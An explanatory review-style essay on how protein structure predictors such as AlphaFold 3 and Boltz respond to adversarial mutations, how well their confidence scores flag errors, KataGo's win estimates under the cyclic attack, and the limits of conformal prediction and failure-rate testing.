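The models responded very differently to the added methyl groups. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the pocket after the first one. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold moved it out gradually as more were added, though it stayed nearby. Boltz-1 left even the fully capped sugar close to the original site. Masters and colleagues treat Chai-1's immediate response as the expected one, but in their own simulation, the sugar with one methyl group was still bound 81% of the time, against 91% for ordinary glucose. This fell to 6% with two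 methyl groups and to zero with three. Chai-1 therefore moved the sugar too early, and AlphaFold 3 was right not to move it after the first methyl group.

They also replaced ATP's phosphate tail with chains carrying one, two or three positive charges. The positively charged pocket should repel such a chain, and in simulations the altered molecules never stayed bound. All four models left the molecule in place when it had one positive charge. When it had three, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the charged part partly out of the pocket but left the rest bound, while RoseTTAFold and Chai-1 hardly moved the molecule.

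These partial responses suggest that the models do not ignore physics altogether. In the dissimilar-residue test, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 also stacked ATP's flat ring against a newly introduced tryptophan, a favourable arrangement. They had learned real regularities about which atoms fit well together, but the familiar pocket influenced their predictions more.

### Changing up to 70% of a protein

Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, tested whether AlphaFold 3's prediction of the protein itself changes when it should. They took 200 proteins, half single chains and half complexes of several chains, whose structures appeared after AlphaFold 3's training data ended in September 2021. Half of each group had a relative in the older data that shared at least 30% of its sequence.

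For each protein, they replaced 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and finally 70% of the residues, keeping the earlier replacements at every step. They chose substitutions to do as much damage as possible, such as a large polar residue in place of a small water-avoiding one. They also favoured the middle of the chain, which is more likely to form the protein's core. In a chain of L residues, numbered from 0, residue *i* had the weight

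w(i) = 0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − |i − (L−1)/2| / ((L−1)/2))

so a residue in the middle had ten times the weight of one at either end. Targeting buried residues directly gave nearly the same results.

The predicted folds hardly changed at first. With 40% of residues replaced, the average prediction for a single chain still had a TM-score of at least 0.5 against the prediction for the original sequence, which means roughly the same fold. Over 40% of the multi-chain complexes also kept their fold. Contacts between chains were more fragile. With 20% of residues replaced, about half of the interfaces no longer matched the original prediction. Proteins with relatives in the training data behaved no differently from those without. Feldman and colleagues write in their discussion that the fold survived changes to as much as 70% of the sequence, but their results show that it collapsed at that level.

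Feldman and colleagues deleted up to 10% of the residues in each protein, again favouring the middle. The great majority of single chains kept their predicted fold, although deletions should do even more damage.

AlphaFold 3's confidence fell more slowly than the damage would suggest. Users commonly read a ranking score above 0.6 as high confidence. The score averaged 0.73 with 5% of residues replaced and 0.62 with 20%, and it dropped below 0.6 only at 40%. With deletions, it fell from 0.76 at 1% to 0.48 at 10%.

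In these runs, Feldman and colleagues gave AlphaFold 3 no templates. For the replacement tests, they changed only the target sequence and reused the original alignment, which alone could have kept the prediction from changing. To check, they built new alignments for all the altered sequences. The predictions then changed slightly less than with the reused alignment, so the reuse hadn't caused the result. A new search evidently still finds the original protein's relatives.

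Unlike AlphaFold 3, ESMFold uses no alignment. It relies on a language model that learned to fill in hidden residues in protein sequences. Its predictions for single chains diverged sharply from its original ones when between 20% and 40% of the residues were replaced. In one protein with 40% of its residues replaced, AlphaFold 3's new prediction had a TM-score of 0.75 against its old one, and ESMFold's had 0.29. This suggests that the alignment is partly why AlphaFold 3's predictions change less. It doesn't show that ESMFold's altered structures are correct, and ESMFold is less accurate than AlphaFold 3 on ordinary proteins.

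### What should the prediction have been?

Feldman and colleagues compared each new prediction with the model's own first prediction to see whether the output responds to damage to the input. They repeated the comparison against the experimental structures of the unaltered proteins and found a similar trend. Both comparisons measure how little the prediction changed, but they can't show that the new prediction was wrong, because nobody knows the true structures of the altered proteins.

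Natural proteins often keep their fold even when much of their sequence changes. *Protein Folding Neural Networks Are Not Robust* (Jha, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2021) cites older work showing that the structures of two natural proteins that share half their sequence typically match to within about 1 Å, and those of pairs that share 40% to within about 2.5 Å. A protein with 40% of its residues replaced still shares 60% with the original, so an unchanged fold would be the right prediction if the replacements were like those that evolution makes.

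Feldman and colleagues reply that evolution filters out changes that stop a protein from working, so natural relatives can share only 40% of their residues and still work. They instead chose mutations that should ruin the fold. They think some proteins may tolerate the lighter mutations, but that this can't account for 200 proteins at 20% to 70%. Their argument is convincing for the heavier mutations, though they acknowledge that they didn't verify the effects in a laboratory.

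If the altered protein no longer folds, it has no single correct structure, and the best a predictor can do is report low confidence. By that standard, AlphaFold 3 gave some warning when 40% of a protein's residues were replaced with poorly chosen ones, because its confidence score fell below the usual threshold. It gave no such warning at 20%, where the score averaged 0.62.

Biologists can't tell whether a mutation breaks a protein by comparing AlphaFold 3's predictions with and without the mutation, because the two will usually look alike whether or not it does. Protein designers face a related problem, because some design programs, such as BindCraft, change a sequence step by step in whatever direction improves the predicted structure. Feldman and colleagues argue that these steps carry little information if the prediction doesn't respond to the sequence.

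### Picking the best of five

Feldman and colleagues also tested how often the structure AlphaFold was most confident in, out of five candidates, was the most accurate. They used 100 unaltered proteins without close relatives in the training data and measured accuracy against experimental structures. The most confident candidate was the most accurate about 25% of the time for AlphaFold 3 and at most 35% of the time for AlphaFold 2. Across all their comparisons, the rate was between 16% and 35%.

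Picking one of the five at random would succeed 20% of the time, so these scores are close to useless for choosing among candidates. The choice usually matters little, because the five are nearly the same. A wrong pick lowered the TM-score by about 0.01 on average for AlphaFold 3 and about 0.02 for AlphaFold 2. The largest drops were 0.17 in TM-score and over 0.40 in DockQ, which rates from 0 to 1 how well the predicted contact between two chains matches the real one. Someone designing a drug to block that contact could be working from a badly wrong structure when one of the other four was much better.

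Confidence was more informative about which proteins the models had predicted correctly. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.72 for AlphaFold 3 and 0.83 for AlphaFold 2 on complexes, and 0.59 and 0.44 on single chains.

Feldman and colleagues also searched the older data for the known structure most similar to each of their 200 proteins. AlphaFold 3's confidence in a single-chain protein rose with the closeness of that match (a correlation of 0.39) but was unrelated to how much sequence the two shared. They conclude that confidence partly measures familiarity. That is probably true, but the correlation alone doesn't show a defect, because confidence should be higher on familiar shapes if AlphaFold 3 is also more accurate on them. The correlation also accounts for only about 15% of the variation in confidence.

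### Earlier attacks found the opposite failure

The first attacks on structure predictors aimed to cause large errors with tiny changes to the input, as attacks on image classifiers do. Jha and colleagues attacked RoseTTAFold, an open-source predictor from the same year as AlphaFold 2. They reasoned that a small, biologically mild change to a sequence should leave the structure nearly unchanged, and searched for such changes that moved the predicted structure as far as possible.

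To define "mild", they used BLOSUM62, a table of scores B for how readily one amino acid replaces another in related proteins. The distance between a sequence S and an altered version S′ of the same length is

D(S, S′) = Σ over positions i of (B(s_i, s_i) − B(s_i, s′_i))

Replacing lysine with the similar amino acid arginine adds 3 to the distance, and replacing tryptophan with glycine adds 13. Jha and colleagues allowed a total distance of 20. Within that limit, changing about five residues moved RoseTTAFold's prediction by between 0.119 Å and 34.162 Å (RMSD), depending on the protein. The predictions that moved most were also the least accurate to begin with, with a correlation of 0.917 in magnitude. Instability is therefore a useful warning sign of a bad prediction, even when nobody is attacking the model.

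Alkhouri, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of AlphaFold*, applied the same idea to AlphaFold 2 on 111 proteins related to COVID-19. For each protein, they generated 20 random versions with at most five changed residues and a BLOSUM62 distance of at most 20, and kept the one that moved the prediction most. The average shift was 14.8 Å, but AlphaFold 2's confidence barely changed. For one human protein of 313 residues, the predicted structure moved by 14.4 Å while the average confidence went from 80.2 to 80.6.

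These figures probably overstate the problem. Alkhouri and colleagues measured the distance from AlphaFold 2's own first prediction, and a loose tail or a changed angle between two rigid parts can produce a large RMSD on its own. Their proteins had an average confidence of 78, and some scored far lower. Low confidence often indicates regions without a fixed shape, which AlphaFold 2 can draw in many ways because there is no single correct structure. The 20 random versions also moved the structure a good deal on average, not only in the worst case. For the protein just mentioned, the average shift was 9.2 Å, so finding a large shift didn't require searching for a rare input.

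*AF2-Mutation*, by Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2023), provides a better-controlled test. They compared predictions with experimental structures using lDDT, which scores from 0 to 100 how well the distances between nearby atoms match. Because lDDT includes only local distances, a swinging tail lowers the score much less. They allowed three edits per protein and searched for the most damaging ones with differential evolution, which repeatedly combines candidate edits and keeps the better ones, here with a population of 32 over four generations.

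The headline result, a drop of 46.6 points from three edits, is an extreme case. On average, accuracy fell by 4.4 points when the attacks could only replace residues and by 10.8 points when they could also insert and delete residues. Two of the replacement attacks made the prediction more accurate.

Most of the damage in their search came from a shortcut. They patched the old alignment for each candidate because building a new one would have taken too long. With the patched alignments, insertions, deletions and replacements together lowered the score by 33.3 points on average. With proper alignments for the final sequences, the loss was 10.8 points. The smaller figure is the relevant one for ordinary users, who get the proper alignment. The target sequence was the same in both runs, so the difference also shows how heavily AlphaFold 2 depends on the alignment.

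Some large changes in predictions may be correct. Yuan and colleagues altered three residues in SPNS2, a protein that carries molecules across the cell membrane by alternating between a shape open to the inside of the cell and one open to the outside. The prediction switched from the inward-open shape to the outward-open one. Other researchers think a bond formed by one of the altered residues stabilises the inward-open shape, so the real protein might also switch.

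The early attacks and Feldman and colleagues' tests gave seemingly contradictory results, but they chose changes and measured the effects differently. The attackers made a few mild edits, kept the most damaging version, and in two of the three studies scored it with RMSD. Feldman and colleagues made many harsh edits without searching for a bad case and relied mainly on the more forgiving TM-score. They also tested a newer model.

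A program that infers structure mainly from related sequences would be expected to make both kinds of error. When the alignment contains many relatives that agree, one damaged sequence has little weight and the predicted fold stays the same. A small edit can change the predicted shape when there are few relatives or their evidence is ambiguous. A program that computed energies would respond to how much an edit disturbs the forces in the protein, so burying a charge would affect its prediction more than replacing a surface residue with a similar one.

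### Proteins with two folds

Researchers can test the same question on a few natural proteins without altering them. A fold-switching protein has one sequence but two stable shapes, and it often switches between them in response to a partner molecule. Part of the chain may be a helix in one shape and a flat sheet in the other. Laboratories have solved both shapes for some of these proteins, so predictions can be checked against them.

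Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested 92 such proteins. AlphaFold 2's training data probably included both shapes of each protein. The researchers ran AlphaFold 2 in its standard modes, AlphaFold 3 with as many binding partners as its server allowed, and two methods that alter the alignment to try to produce a second shape. SPEACH_AF masks some of the alignment's columns, and AF-cluster splits the alignment into groups of similar sequences and predicts a structure from each.

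AlphaFold 3 produced both shapes for 7 of the 92 proteins. AF-cluster did best, with 18. All the methods together produced more than 280,000 predictions and got both shapes for 32 proteins, or 35%. For 56 of the proteins, the alignment contained evidence for both shapes, but AlphaFold 2 missed one shape in 35 of those cases.

Wrong structures tended to get higher confidence scores. About 30% of AF-cluster's predictions matched neither known shape, but among its highest-ranked predictions the figure was nearly 70%. AlphaFold 2 also did no better than chance at scoring the more stable of the two shapes higher, though Chakravarty and colleagues describe its scoring as very reliable for proteins with a single shape.

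They then tried seven fold-switching proteins whose second shape became known only after the models were trained. About 280,000 more predictions captured one of the seven. This sample is too small to show a drop from 35%, since a method with that success rate would get one or none of seven right about 23% of the time.

Feldman and colleagues also ran their mutation test on 15 fold-switching proteins, mutating the regions that control the switch. AlphaFold 3's predictions stayed close to the originals until 40% of the residues had changed, which they interpreted as a failure to respond to known switching mutations. But apart from the choice of regions, they used much the same procedure as before, including deliberately damaging substitutions. An altered protein might therefore have unfolded instead of switching, which makes this a weaker test than Chakravarty and colleagues' comparison with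 two solved structures.

### Remembered structures or learned physics

Researchers disagree about why AlphaFold 2 sometimes finds a second shape. One group proposes that it has learned something like an energy function, a rule for how stable a structure is, and combines it with evidence from the alignment. On this view, removing sequences from the alignment weakens the evidence for the main shape and lets the network find other stable ones. AlphaFold 2 has found alternative shapes in more than a dozen protein families, which supports the idea.

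Lauren Porter's group at the US National Institutes of Health, which includes Chakravarty and Schafer, holds that AlphaFold 2 mostly matches patterns to structures from its training. The review *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* sets out this hypothesis and the competing one. The group's strongest evidence comes from cases where AlphaFold 2 predicted a structure from its training data instead of the one that the alignment supported. In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2025) compared the two hypotheses by using CFold, a version of the AlphaFold 2 network trained on fewer structures, to test shapes that the network had not trained on. They attribute some of AlphaFold 2's successes to its training set.

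In Masters and colleagues' tests, ATP stayed in pockets that had no room for it. If the models had learned an energy function, their predictions should have changed much more. But memorization alone wouldn't explain why AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the capped sugar out of its pocket. Lu and Huang take a position between the two. They argue that a model trained on real structures implicitly learns some of the physics that shaped them, along with patterns unrelated to physics. In their view, the model fails on inputs unlike its training data because those patterns don't carry over.

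The best counterexample to the memorisation view is a new protein designed to bind the cancer drug exatecan, although no known structure contained the drug. Researchers designed it by alternating between AlphaFold 3, which predicted the protein and drug together, and a program that redesigned the sequence. AlphaFold 3 therefore provided useful guidance about a molecule whose binding it could not have memorised from a known structure.

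A design project can tolerate many wrong predictions, however, because researchers test the candidates in the laboratory and need only one that works. Lu and Huang show that many designs fail to bind in experiments despite passing a common AlphaFold 3 confidence threshold. They also cite an analysis of 3,766 tested designs in which physics-based measures helped separate binders from non-binders better than the predictors' own scores could alone.

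### Unfamiliar drug targets

Drug chemists rarely replace a whole binding pocket, but they often work on proteins that differ from those in a model's training data. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* (Zhang, Friesner and colleagues, 2026) tested Boltz-1x, an open co-folding model, on G protein-coupled receptors. These membrane proteins pass signals into the cell and are a major class of drug targets. The test set had 253 human receptor structures with bound ligands, all from families absent from the model's training data.

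Boltz predicted the receptors well, with an average error of 1.44 Å in the part that spans the membrane, but it placed ligands much less accurately. Its top-ranked prediction was within 2.5 Å of the true position in 37% of cases, and at least one of its top five predictions was that close in 45%. AlphaFold 3 scored 81% on PoseBusters with a stricter limit of 2 Å, but the two results come from different models and different mixes of proteins, so the gap between them doesn't precisely measure how much unfamiliarity reduces accuracy.

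Many of the worst errors involved allosteric ligands, which bind away from the receptor's main pocket. Boltz often put them in the main pocket, as the four models did with ATP. *Fine-Tuning DiffDock‑L for Allosteric Kinase Docking* describes a similar weakness in AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 on kinases, the family of enzymes that includes CDK2. Both models predicted the proteins accurately but, by RMSD, placed allosteric ligands less accurately than ordinary ones. A measure based on local contacts showed little difference.

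Zhang and colleagues' results don't fit a simple memorisation account either. In their set, ligand accuracy was not clearly related to how similar the receptor or ligand was to the training data. Boltz sometimes did very well when both were unfamiliar and sometimes failed when both were familiar.

Their test of a newer version, Boltz-2, suggests the opposite. Boltz-2's training data included 73 of the 253 structures, and its gains were mostly on those. On the other 180, it was not significantly better than the older model, so its gains on the full set would overstate its improvement on structures outside its training data.

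A ligand that is slightly out of place can be as misleading as one in the wrong pocket. Zhang and colleagues tested Boltz's structures with FEP+, a commercial program that calculates from physical simulations how strongly related molecules bind. They found 14 series of related molecules for which FEP+ reproduced the measured strengths when it started from the experimental structure, but it failed on seven of these when it started from Boltz's structures.

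Zhang and colleagues also tried to repair the predictions with two physics-based docking programs. In 84 cases, Boltz had put the ligand in roughly the right place but in the wrong position, and the programs' top five results included a good position in 45 of these cases. In 55 others, Boltz had put the ligand more than 5 Å from the right place, and they didn't attempt a repair because the programs need to know the binding site in advance. Three of the four authors work for Schrödinger, which sells these programs, so they have an interest in showing that predictions need this kind of repair.

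## Does a system's own confidence warn of its worst errors?

If a Go engine's win probability or AlphaFold's pLDDT were always low when an answer was badly wrong, users could avoid the worst errors by rejecting low-scoring answers, without needing an oracle or an adversary. But the usual test of a confidence score measures an average, and a score can pass it while being wrong every time on a small class of inputs.

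### What calibration means

A confidence score is calibrated if its values match how often the system is right. Among all predictions made with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct. As a formula,

P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every value of c

Calibration averages over all predictions with the same confidence. Suppose a structure predictor makes 1,000 predictions with 90% confidence, 900 for ordinary proteins and 100 for one unusual family. If it gets all 900 right and all 100 wrong, it is perfectly calibrated. A biologist who recognises the family could do much better by trusting the predictor only outside that family.

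A calibrated score can also be uninformative. An engine that wins 60% of its games and estimates its chance of winning at 60% in every position is calibrated, but its estimate is the same in a good position as in a lost one.

Rare flaws barely affect calibration. The made-up Go program with the one-in-a-million losing position could estimate a 99.9% chance of winning in every game. That estimate would be far too high in the losing position, but a calibration test on ordinary games would not detect the error.

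### KataGo's win estimate during the cyclic attack

Training pushes a Go engine's win estimate towards the results of its own games, so the estimate should be roughly calibrated on positions that self-play produces. Wang and colleagues logged the estimates of KataGo and the adversary on every turn of games that reached positions self-play almost never produces. KataGo's estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of a game that it lost, then collapsed, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring.

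KataGo's estimate of its winning chances collapsed too late to help. On average, its last chance to avoid losing came several moves before the capture, so an operator who waited for the estimate to fall before taking over would usually have found the game already lost.

Wang and colleagues also measured the error in KataGo's forecasts with the binary cross-entropy, −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecast gave to the actual result. A 99% forecast of a KataGo win has an error of 0.01 if KataGo wins and 4.6 if it loses. A 50% forecast has an error of 0.69 either way, so it would have been much better than the 99% forecasts KataGo made in games it went on to lose. In the games the adversary won, the average error was well above its self-play level for most of the game and came close to that level only 40 to 50 moves from the end.

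In some games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning swung wildly before it settled on a loss. In one randomly chosen game, this happened between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight, in which the players repeatedly capture and recapture a single stone. Such swings could serve as a warning, but they don't occur in every game. The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less confident than KataGo's, probably because the adversary had trained on games of this kind, while KataGo's training had included very few rings of stones.

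More search made KataGo's judgement of the decisive positions more accurate, though not accurate enough to prevent most of the losses.

### AlphaFold's confidence against X-ray data

pLDDT is AlphaFold's prediction of its own lDDT score, the measure of local accuracy that Yuan and colleagues used. The review *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* explains the calculation. It takes every pair of atoms within 15 Å of each other in the experimental structure and checks whether the predicted distance between them is right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. The score is the average percentage of distances that pass. If every distance around a residue were off by 1.5 Å, all of them would pass at the two looser limits and fail at the two stricter ones, for a score of 50.

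*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with maps from X-ray crystallography. These maps show where the electrons in a crystal are, and researchers fit a model of the atoms into them. The study used 102 maps made with help from AlphaFold predictions but without any information from the published models, so any bias in the maps should favour AlphaFold. The published models still matched the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86 against 0.56 for the predictions.

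They then measured how far the central carbon atom of each residue was from its position in the published model, and grouped the distances by pLDDT. For comparison, they did the same for pairs of experimental structures, each pair showing the same protein in two crystal forms.

| pLDDT | Share of residues in the sample | Median error | Off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|---|
| over 90 | 86% | 0.6 Å | 10% |
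| 80 to 90 | 10% | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 2% | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| under 70 | 2% | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| two crystal forms of one protein | – | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Confidence is informative, because errors become larger and more common with each lower group in the table. But even in the top group, which AlphaFold's users read as very high confidence, one residue in ten was off by more than 2 Å, twice the rate between two crystal forms of the same protein. Since 86% of the residues were in this group, it contained about two-thirds of all the large errors, and a user who discarded every residue scoring below 90 would have kept most of them.

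pLDDT does not estimate some of these errors. Terwilliger and colleagues measured them after superimposing the whole predicted chain on the published one, so if AlphaFold gets the angle between two parts of a protein slightly wrong, many residues count as misplaced even though their immediate surroundings are right. AlphaFold has a separate score for the relative position of distant parts, the predicted aligned error. When Terwilliger and colleagues bent each prediction to remove such distortions, its average correlation with the map rose from 0.56 to 0.67, still well below the published models' 0.86.

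They also tested the side chains separately by attaching each predicted side chain to the experimental backbone. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of the side chains differed from the published model by 1.5 Å or more, and 7% clearly contradicted the map. For pairs of crystal forms, the figures were 6% and 2%. Errors were no rarer at important sites. The publications describing these structures mentioned 733 residues by name, and the predicted side chains contradicted the map for 53 of them, also 7%. Chemists rely on side-chain positions when fitting a drug into a pocket.

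Most errors were small, but a few were enormous. Their excess kurtosis, which measures how much of the spread comes from extreme values, was over 200, compared with about 0.1 expected if the errors had been normally distributed. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of residues that are completely wrong alongside the median. They also describe pLDDT as unbiased, meaning that it is as likely to be too low as too high. Even so, some residues with very high confidence are in completely the wrong place.

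The sample was easier to predict than most of what biologists look up. Only 36% of residues across all human proteins have a pLDDT above 90, compared with 86% in this study. The sample also had few residues below 80, so the error rates for the lower-confidence groups are less certain.

### Structure where a protein has none

Many proteins have regions with no stable shape (intrinsically disordered regions). AlphaFold 2 usually predicts them as long, loose loops with low confidence, and a confidence score (pLDDT) below 50 is a useful sign of disorder. AlphaFold 3 can turn a disordered region into a compact fold that looks plausible. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) describes how AlphaFold 3's developers tried to prevent this by adding structures predicted by an earlier model, AlphaFold-Multimer, to the training data. AlphaFold-Multimer predicts disordered regions as extended loops,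 so AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same.

*Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (Gopalan and Narayanan, 2025) says that AlphaFold 3's developers reported that any remaining invented structure usually gets low confidence. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* is less reassuring, suggesting that AlphaFold 3 may fold some regions that AlphaFold 2 left loose and may be more confident than AlphaFold 2 in others.

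Gopalan and Narayanan ran AlphaFold 3 on 72 proteins from DisProt, a database of experimentally established disorder. Each protein was at least three-quarters disordered. They counted a residue as ordered if its pLDDT was above 70, and found that the predictions did not match the database for 32% of residues. They classed 22% of residues as hallucinations and the other 10% as possible effects of context, since experiments show that those residues can become structured in some circumstances, such as when they bind a partner.

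The 22% includes both invented structure and the opposite error, in which AlphaFold 3 gave low confidence to residues that the database lists as ordered. Gopalan and Narayanan judged order from the confidence score rather than the predicted shapes, and they acknowledge that a fixed cut-off of 70 can mislead. Their more useful finding is that the scores hardly changed between random seeds. If AlphaFold 3 confidently gives a disordered region a structure, running it again will probably produce the same mistake, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that the prediction is right.

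AlphaFold 2's predictions fill a public database of more than 200 million structures. In a larger study, *Fold or flop*, Sarti and Cazals (2026) looked for implausible shapes among its predictions for human proteins. They counted how many other residues lie within 10 Å of each residue, and compared the pattern of counts around it with the patterns around 100,000 residues labelled as plausible or implausible. Each residue's packing score was the average label of its 100 closest matches. In 15.8% of 23,393 human predictions, at least a tenth of the residues had both a low packing score and a pLDDT of 70 or more. In 2.1%, at least half did.

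Most of these residues were in long, bent helices, which AlphaFold 2 often predicts in disordered regions. A long helix can have normal geometry at every point, so pLDDT, a local measure, can be high even when the helix as a whole could not exist. Three standard programs for checking protein structures also failed to separate such helices from genuinely disordered regions.

The 15.8% is not an error rate either. Some of the implausible examples came from a rule that Sarti and Cazals wrote to detect bent helices, so the packing score was bound to flag similar ones. They have not yet tested the score systematically on newly solved structures. Their comparison with DisProt provides independent evidence, because it uses experimental annotations for 273 proteins that have no solved structure. In the worst-affected groups, AlphaFold 2 predicted helices or sheets for up to 80% of the residues known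 to be disordered. Some of these could be shapes that the region adopts when it binds a partner, but a user can't identify them from AlphaFold's confidence score.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Developers can correct a confidence score by checking it against cases with known answers. Conformal prediction is a general method for doing this, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain how to apply it to any model. For a program that predicts where a drug molecule sits on a protein, the steps could be:

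1. Set aside 999 complexes with known structures that the program didn't train on.
2. Run the program on each and record the error, the distance between the predicted and true positions.
3. Sort the errors and take the 950th smallest. Suppose it is 3 Å.
4. For a new complex, output every position within 3 Å of the predicted one, instead of a single position.

If the new complex comes from the same source as the 999 held-out complexes, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 95% chance (950 in 1,000) of being no larger than the cut-off. In general, with n held-out cases and an allowed error rate α, the cut-off is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest error, where the brackets mean rounding up. Under the same condition, the output set contains the true answer with a probability of at least 1 − α.

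The proof does not depend on how good the program is or how the data are distributed, but a bad program produces large sets. The developer can divide each error by the program's own uncertainty in step 2 and multiply the cut-off by that uncertainty in step 4, which makes the sets smaller for confident predictions and larger for doubtful ones. If the program's uncertainty is meaningless, the guarantee still holds, but the sets are less useful.

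The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of held-out calibration cases. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the true coverage (the share of new cases whose prediction set contains the right answer) is typically between 88% and 92%.

### How 95% coverage can mean 0% on one class

Suppose that 95% of complexes are ordinary, and the program places their ligands within 3 Å. The other 5% involve allosteric ligands, which the program always puts in the wrong pocket, more than 20 Å away. A calibration set might contain 950 ordinary complexes and 49 allosteric ones. The 950th smallest error is then the largest ordinary one, just under 3 Å. The resulting sets contain the true position for practically every ordinary ligand and for no allosteric ligand, so the coverage is

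0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 0% = 95%

This is what the method promised. The allosteric class uses up the whole allowance for error.

If the calibration set had contained 50 allosteric complexes instead of 49, the 950th smallest error would have been an allosteric one, and every prediction set would have had a radius of more than 20 Å, too large to show a chemist which pocket a drug binds in. About half of all randomly drawn calibration sets would contain 50 or more allosteric complexes. Depending on the draw, the program would therefore produce prediction sets that either always miss the allosteric ligands or are nearly useless for all ligands.

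In the first case, the guarantee also fails when the mix of inputs changes. If half of a company's targets are allosteric, coverage falls to about 50%, and on a project with only allosteric targets it is zero. The guarantee also fails when an opponent can choose the inputs. KataGo's win estimate could have been perfectly calibrated on self-play and still been useless against an adversary that builds a ring in every game.

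A developer who knows about the class can calibrate it separately, so that each group has its own cut-off and the 95% guarantee holds within each one. This takes enough examples of every group. With fewer than 19 held-out cases, the rank needed for 95% coverage is higher than the number of cases, so the set has to contain every possible answer. Someone also has to name the groups beforehand, and before the cyclic attack nobody would have had a reason to calibrate KataGo separately on positions with rings.

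### Why no method can promise coverage on every input

Calibrating each group separately guarantees coverage only for the chosen groups. A user would prefer a guarantee that holds for each individual input. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who predicts that a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg. The doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25. The stronger guarantee would require 95% coverage for every patient, whatever their age, family history and symptoms.

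No useful method can guarantee coverage at every input without assumptions about the data. If inputs vary continuously, a method that guarantees 95% coverage at every input, whatever the distribution, must output intervals of infinite average length at almost every input. Barber and colleagues credit the proof to earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman. An exact input practically never occurs twice, so the held-out data contain no other example of it. Without an assumption about how smoothly errors vary, the method can't rule out that the model fails only at that input.

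Barber and colleagues then asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, with coverage of 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the inputs. A simple way to achieve this is to raise average coverage to 1 − αδ, because a group of that size with an error rate above α would by itself push the overall error rate above αδ. To get 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, the doctor would need average coverage of 99.5%, which would require much wider intervals.

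Their main theorem shows that no method can do substantially better. Let L(p) be the shortest average length of intervals with coverage p that someone who knew the true distribution could achieve. Then any method that keeps the weaker promise has an average length of at least

the minimum, over c from 0 to 1, of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ)

At c = 1, this is the length from the simple solution. Smaller values of c correspond to a variant that has an even higher coverage target and leaves a few randomly chosen sets empty.

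These requirements become extreme for rare failures. Guaranteeing 95% coverage in every group as rare as one input in a million would require average coverage of 99.999995%. With fewer than about 20 million held-out cases, the standard method would output the set of all possible answers.

Even with this theorem, Barber and colleagues show that useful guarantees are possible if the developer has enough data and limits the guarantees to a simple enough collection of groups, such as patients similar to a given one. The other option is to assume that similar inputs have similar errors. Researchers are still looking for guarantees stronger than the plain average, as *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) describes, but they face the same limits.

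The smoothness assumption is reasonable for blood pressure but much riskier for Go, where many KataGo networks judged a ring and a nearly identical broken ring very differently.

### What a confidence score is good for

Confidence scores help users decide what to check first. In Terwilliger and colleagues' sample, residues with a pLDDT below 90 made up 14% of the total but contained about a third of the large errors. Checking these residues would therefore find more than twice as many large errors as checking the same number at random. Residues below 70 made up 2% of the total and contained about 12% of the large errors.

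The predictions are also useful when the user has data that can expose a confident mistake. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that Terwilliger and colleagues used AlphaFold predictions as starting models for 215 crystal structures that researchers had solved with a harder experimental method. This worked for 208 of them, and automated refinement then produced high-quality models for most. Each prediction only had to be close enough to start from, because the X-ray data could correct its errors.

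Using confidence to skip a check is riskier. It works if the inputs come from the same source as the cases the developer calibrated on and the user can accept the known error rate. A Go student reviewing an ordinary game can rely on KataGo's 99% estimate, because the players had no reason to build a ring. But someone who bets on KataGo against a stranger can't rely on it, since the stranger may have chosen the position because KataGo is confident in it.

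## What can testing show about failures nobody has seen?

An evaluator who doesn't trust a program's confidence score can run the program many times and count its failures. If it never fails, its failure rate is probably low, and a short calculation gives an upper limit. Halving that limit takes twice as many tests, and the limit applies only to inputs like the tested ones. Evaluators can also search for failures, as the Go attackers did, or use statistical methods to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in a test of practical size.

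### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails each trial independently with probability *p*. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have been a one-in-twenty event:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

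p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if the true failure rate is above 3/n, a run of *n* trials will show at least one failure more than 95% of the time. After a run with no failures, the probability that the rate is below 3/n also depends on how plausible different rates were before the test, so it may not be 95%.

A Go program that wins 3,000 games in a row has a loss rate of at most about 0.1% against those opponents. A hypothetical program that loses whenever it reaches a position that comes up once in a million games would have only a 0.3% chance of reaching it in 3,000 games.

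If n tests produce no failures, raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% raises the upper limit on the failure rate only from 3/n to 4.6/n. One failure among the n tests would raise the 95% limit to 4.7/n. Lowering the limit by a factor of ten takes ten times as many tests.

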